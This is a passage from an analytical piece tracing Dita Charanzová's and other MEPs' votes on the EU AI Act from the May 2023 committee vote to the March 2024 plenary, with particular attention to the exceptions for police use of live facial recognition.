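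Seventeen members of Renew Europe took part in the vote. Charanzová abstained, as did Andrus Ansip, a former prime minister of Estonia, and Morten Løkkegaard of Denmark. The other fourteen voted in favour, including Tudorache and Hahn, her co-signatories of a year earlier.

Parltrack's page for the Act has no explanation of vote by Charanzová, and she did not mention the abstention in her plenary speech a month later. She may have explained it to colleagues or to a journalist.

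The other nine abstentions don't help explain hers, because it is hard to imagine one objection that all nine members shared. Five belonged to Identity and Democracy, a group of nationalist parties, one to the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), and two to the Left. The ninth was Andreas Schwab, a German member of the EPP. The seven members who voted against were just as mixed. They included Kokalari, who wanted to let the police use live facial recognition, and Konečná, who thought the text protected workers too little.

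Comparing the text with Charanzová's amendments does not settle the matter either, because she had only one vote on the whole package. The text followed amendment 613 on regulatory burdens but went far beyond amendment 404 on foundation models.

### The EPP's amendments on live facial recognition

On 14 June 2023 the full Parliament voted on its position for the talks with the governments, not on the final law. According to the minutes, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act ***I (vote)* (2023), members approved the text, and Tudorache then asked them to send it back to the committees so that negotiations could begin. Agence Europe reported that the first session took place that evening.

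The dispute over live facial recognition went back to the Commission's draft, which prohibited the police from using it in public places except for three purposes:

- finding particular victims of crime, including missing children
- preventing a terrorist attack or another specific and imminent threat to people's lives or safety
- finding people suspected of serious crimes

Police would normally have needed advance permission from a court or an independent authority. The committees deleted all three exceptions and extended the ban to everyone, so a shopping centre could not have run such a system either. The EPP wanted to restore exceptions for the police for much the same three purposes.

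The political groups were still divided on the question five days before the vote, according to Agence Europe's *Europe Daily Bulletin No. 13197* (2023). The EPP's amendments, which The European Conservative's *Biometric Surveillance Ban Upheld as EU Parliament Adopts AI Act* described as a "last-minute push", then failed. Table.Media reported that the plenary made no changes to the committees' version. On the day of the vote, EUbusiness (2023) published a statement welcoming the result as decisive protection against live facial recognition in public spaces.

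The defeat affected the negotiations more than the police, because the Act was not yet law. Parliament's negotiators could begin from a complete ban and make the governments bargain for every exception. If the EPP had won, both sides would have started from a text that included exceptions and argued mainly about how wide to make them.

### Her unconfirmed votes of 14 June 2023

The minutes record that day's decisions but not the names of those who voted, and Charanzová's votes are unconfirmed. Parliament publishes the names in a separate annex of roll-call votes.

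The vote on the whole text would show less about her position than the votes before it. *Amendments* (2023), a page on HowTheyVote.eu, which compiles Parliament's roll-call votes, lists 28 of these earlier votes. Ten concerned Article 5, which contains the banned uses. One of these was on amendments 220 to 223, the committees' own changes to the clause on real-time identification. Members who voted against those changes were voting to keep the Commission's exceptions. Members could also support exceptions by voting for one of the new amendments that would have added them to the committees' text.

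A vote for the EPP's exceptions on facial recognition would match Charanzová's remarks to the Czech press, and a vote against them would contradict those remarks unless she objected to the wording. Her vote on the whole text would not show whether she supported the exceptions, because a supporter who had lost that vote could still accept the rest of the text or expect the governments to insist on exceptions anyway.

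Her abstention in May is weak evidence of how she voted in the June plenary. Ninety-three members abstained in that vote, and she may have been one of them, but she had had a month to reconsider, and her group might have pressed her to support a text that one of its own members had negotiated.

### The votes on the final law

The two committees approved the deal with the governments on 13 February 2024. Members were in effect choosing whether to accept the compromise as it stood. Any change would have needed the governments' agreement, and reopening the talks could have pushed the law past the June European elections and into the next Parliament. Eighty-six members voted, 16 fewer than in May 2023. It is unconfirmed whether Charanzová voted.

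The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024) lists Charanzová among the 523 members who voted for the Act in the plenary on 13 March. It records only one roll-call vote on the Act that day, on amendment 808, which contained the entire compromise. Members therefore could not vote separately on the risk levels and the rules on facial recognition.

Charanzová did not correct her vote afterwards. Members have two weeks to do so if they pressed the wrong button or changed their minds, and the list of votes dates from 2 April 2024, after that period had ended. Two members who had voted for the Act corrected their votes, Dorien Rookmaker to a vote against and Monika Hohlmeier to an abstention. Corrections appear below the list for information and do not alter the result.

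The vote fits what she had told the Czech press about facial recognition. The final Act bans the police from using real-time identification in public places, except where strictly necessary to search for abduction victims and missing people, prevent terrorist attacks and other serious threats to life, or find people suspected of certain serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency the police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the data. Each country decides whether to allow its police any of these uses.

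These are roughly the exceptions the EPP had failed to win in June 2023, though Charanzová may have supported the Act for different reasons.

### How her group and the other Czech members voted

Renew Europe largely supported the final Act, with 80 votes for, 2 against and 7 abstentions. Abir Al-Sahlani and Emma Wiesner of Sweden voted against. Six Germans, including Hahn, and Yana Toom of Estonia abstained. Charanzová voted with the majority of her group in March 2024, after being in a small minority in May 2023.

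The Czech members were more divided than Parliament as a whole. Eleven voted for the Act (55%, compared with 85% across Parliament), five voted against and four abstained. HowTheyVote.eu lists one more who did not vote.

| Vote | Czech members |
|---|---|
| For (11) | Charanzová, Hlaváček, Knotek and Kovařík (Renew Europe); Niedermayer, Polčák, Pospíšil, Šojdrová and Zdechovský (EPP); Maxová (Social Democrats); Blaško (no group) |
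| Against (5) | Gregorová, Kolaja and Peksa (Pirates, in the Greens' group); Konečná (the Left); David (Identity and Democracy) |
| Abstained (4) | Tošenovský, Vondra, Vrecionová and Zahradil (ECR) |

The Czech members mostly voted with others from their own party. Charanzová and the three other Czech members of Renew who took part all voted for the Act. All three Pirates voted against it, although the great majority of their group in Parliament voted for it. All four Czech members of the ECR abstained, while most of that group supported the Act.

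Earlier in the same sitting, Parliament approved the European Media Freedom Act, a law meant to protect journalists and the independence of the press. Charanzová voted for it, while Hlaváček, Knotek and Kovařík abstained. So even if their votes in June 2023 were known, they would not reliably show how she voted.

Only four Czech members voted in committee in May 2023. Zdechovský and Kolaja supported the text, Konečná opposed it and Charanzová abstained. In the plenary vote in March 2024, Zdechovský again voted in favour and Konečná against. Kolaja changed his vote from yes to no, and Charanzová went from abstaining to voting yes.

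### From abstention to support

Ansip and Løkkegaard, the other two Renew members who abstained in May 2023, also voted for the final Act. Of the fourteen who had supported the committees' text, four (Hahn, Toom, Moritz Körner and Jan-Christoph Oetjen) abstained on the final Act and one (Al-Sahlani) voted against it.

The exceptions for the police are one possible reason votes changed in both directions, since the committees' text had none and the final Act had three. The table below compares the votes of seven members who spoke about facial recognition or biometric surveillance in June 2023.

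| Member | View in June 2023 | Committee, May 2023 | Plenary, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charanzová (Renew) | Needed in set cases | Abstained | For |
| Kokalari (EPP) | Allow in set cases | Against | For |
| Lenaers (EPP) | Allow in set cases | For | For |
| Hahn (Renew) | Ban | For | Abstained |
| Kolaja (Greens' group) | Ban | For | Against |
| Breyer (Greens' group) | Opposed exceptions | For | Against |
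| Melchior (Renew) | Opposed mass surveillance | For | For |

Everyone in the table who changed position moved in the direction their view on facial recognition would predict. Lenaers and Melchior did not change position, even though Lenaers supported a text without the exceptions he wanted and Melchior supported a law that allowed some of the surveillance she had spoken against. So members' strong views on the subject did not always decide their votes. Seven people, chosen because they had spoken about facial recognition, are too few to show what influenced Parliament as a whole.

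Another possible explanation in Charanzová's case is that the final rules for general-purpose AI were closer to amendment 404 than the committees' version had been. Or she may have preferred an imperfect law to none. She did not yet face that choice in May 2023, when the text was still a draft for negotiation. Parltrack lists no explanation of her March 2024 vote either.
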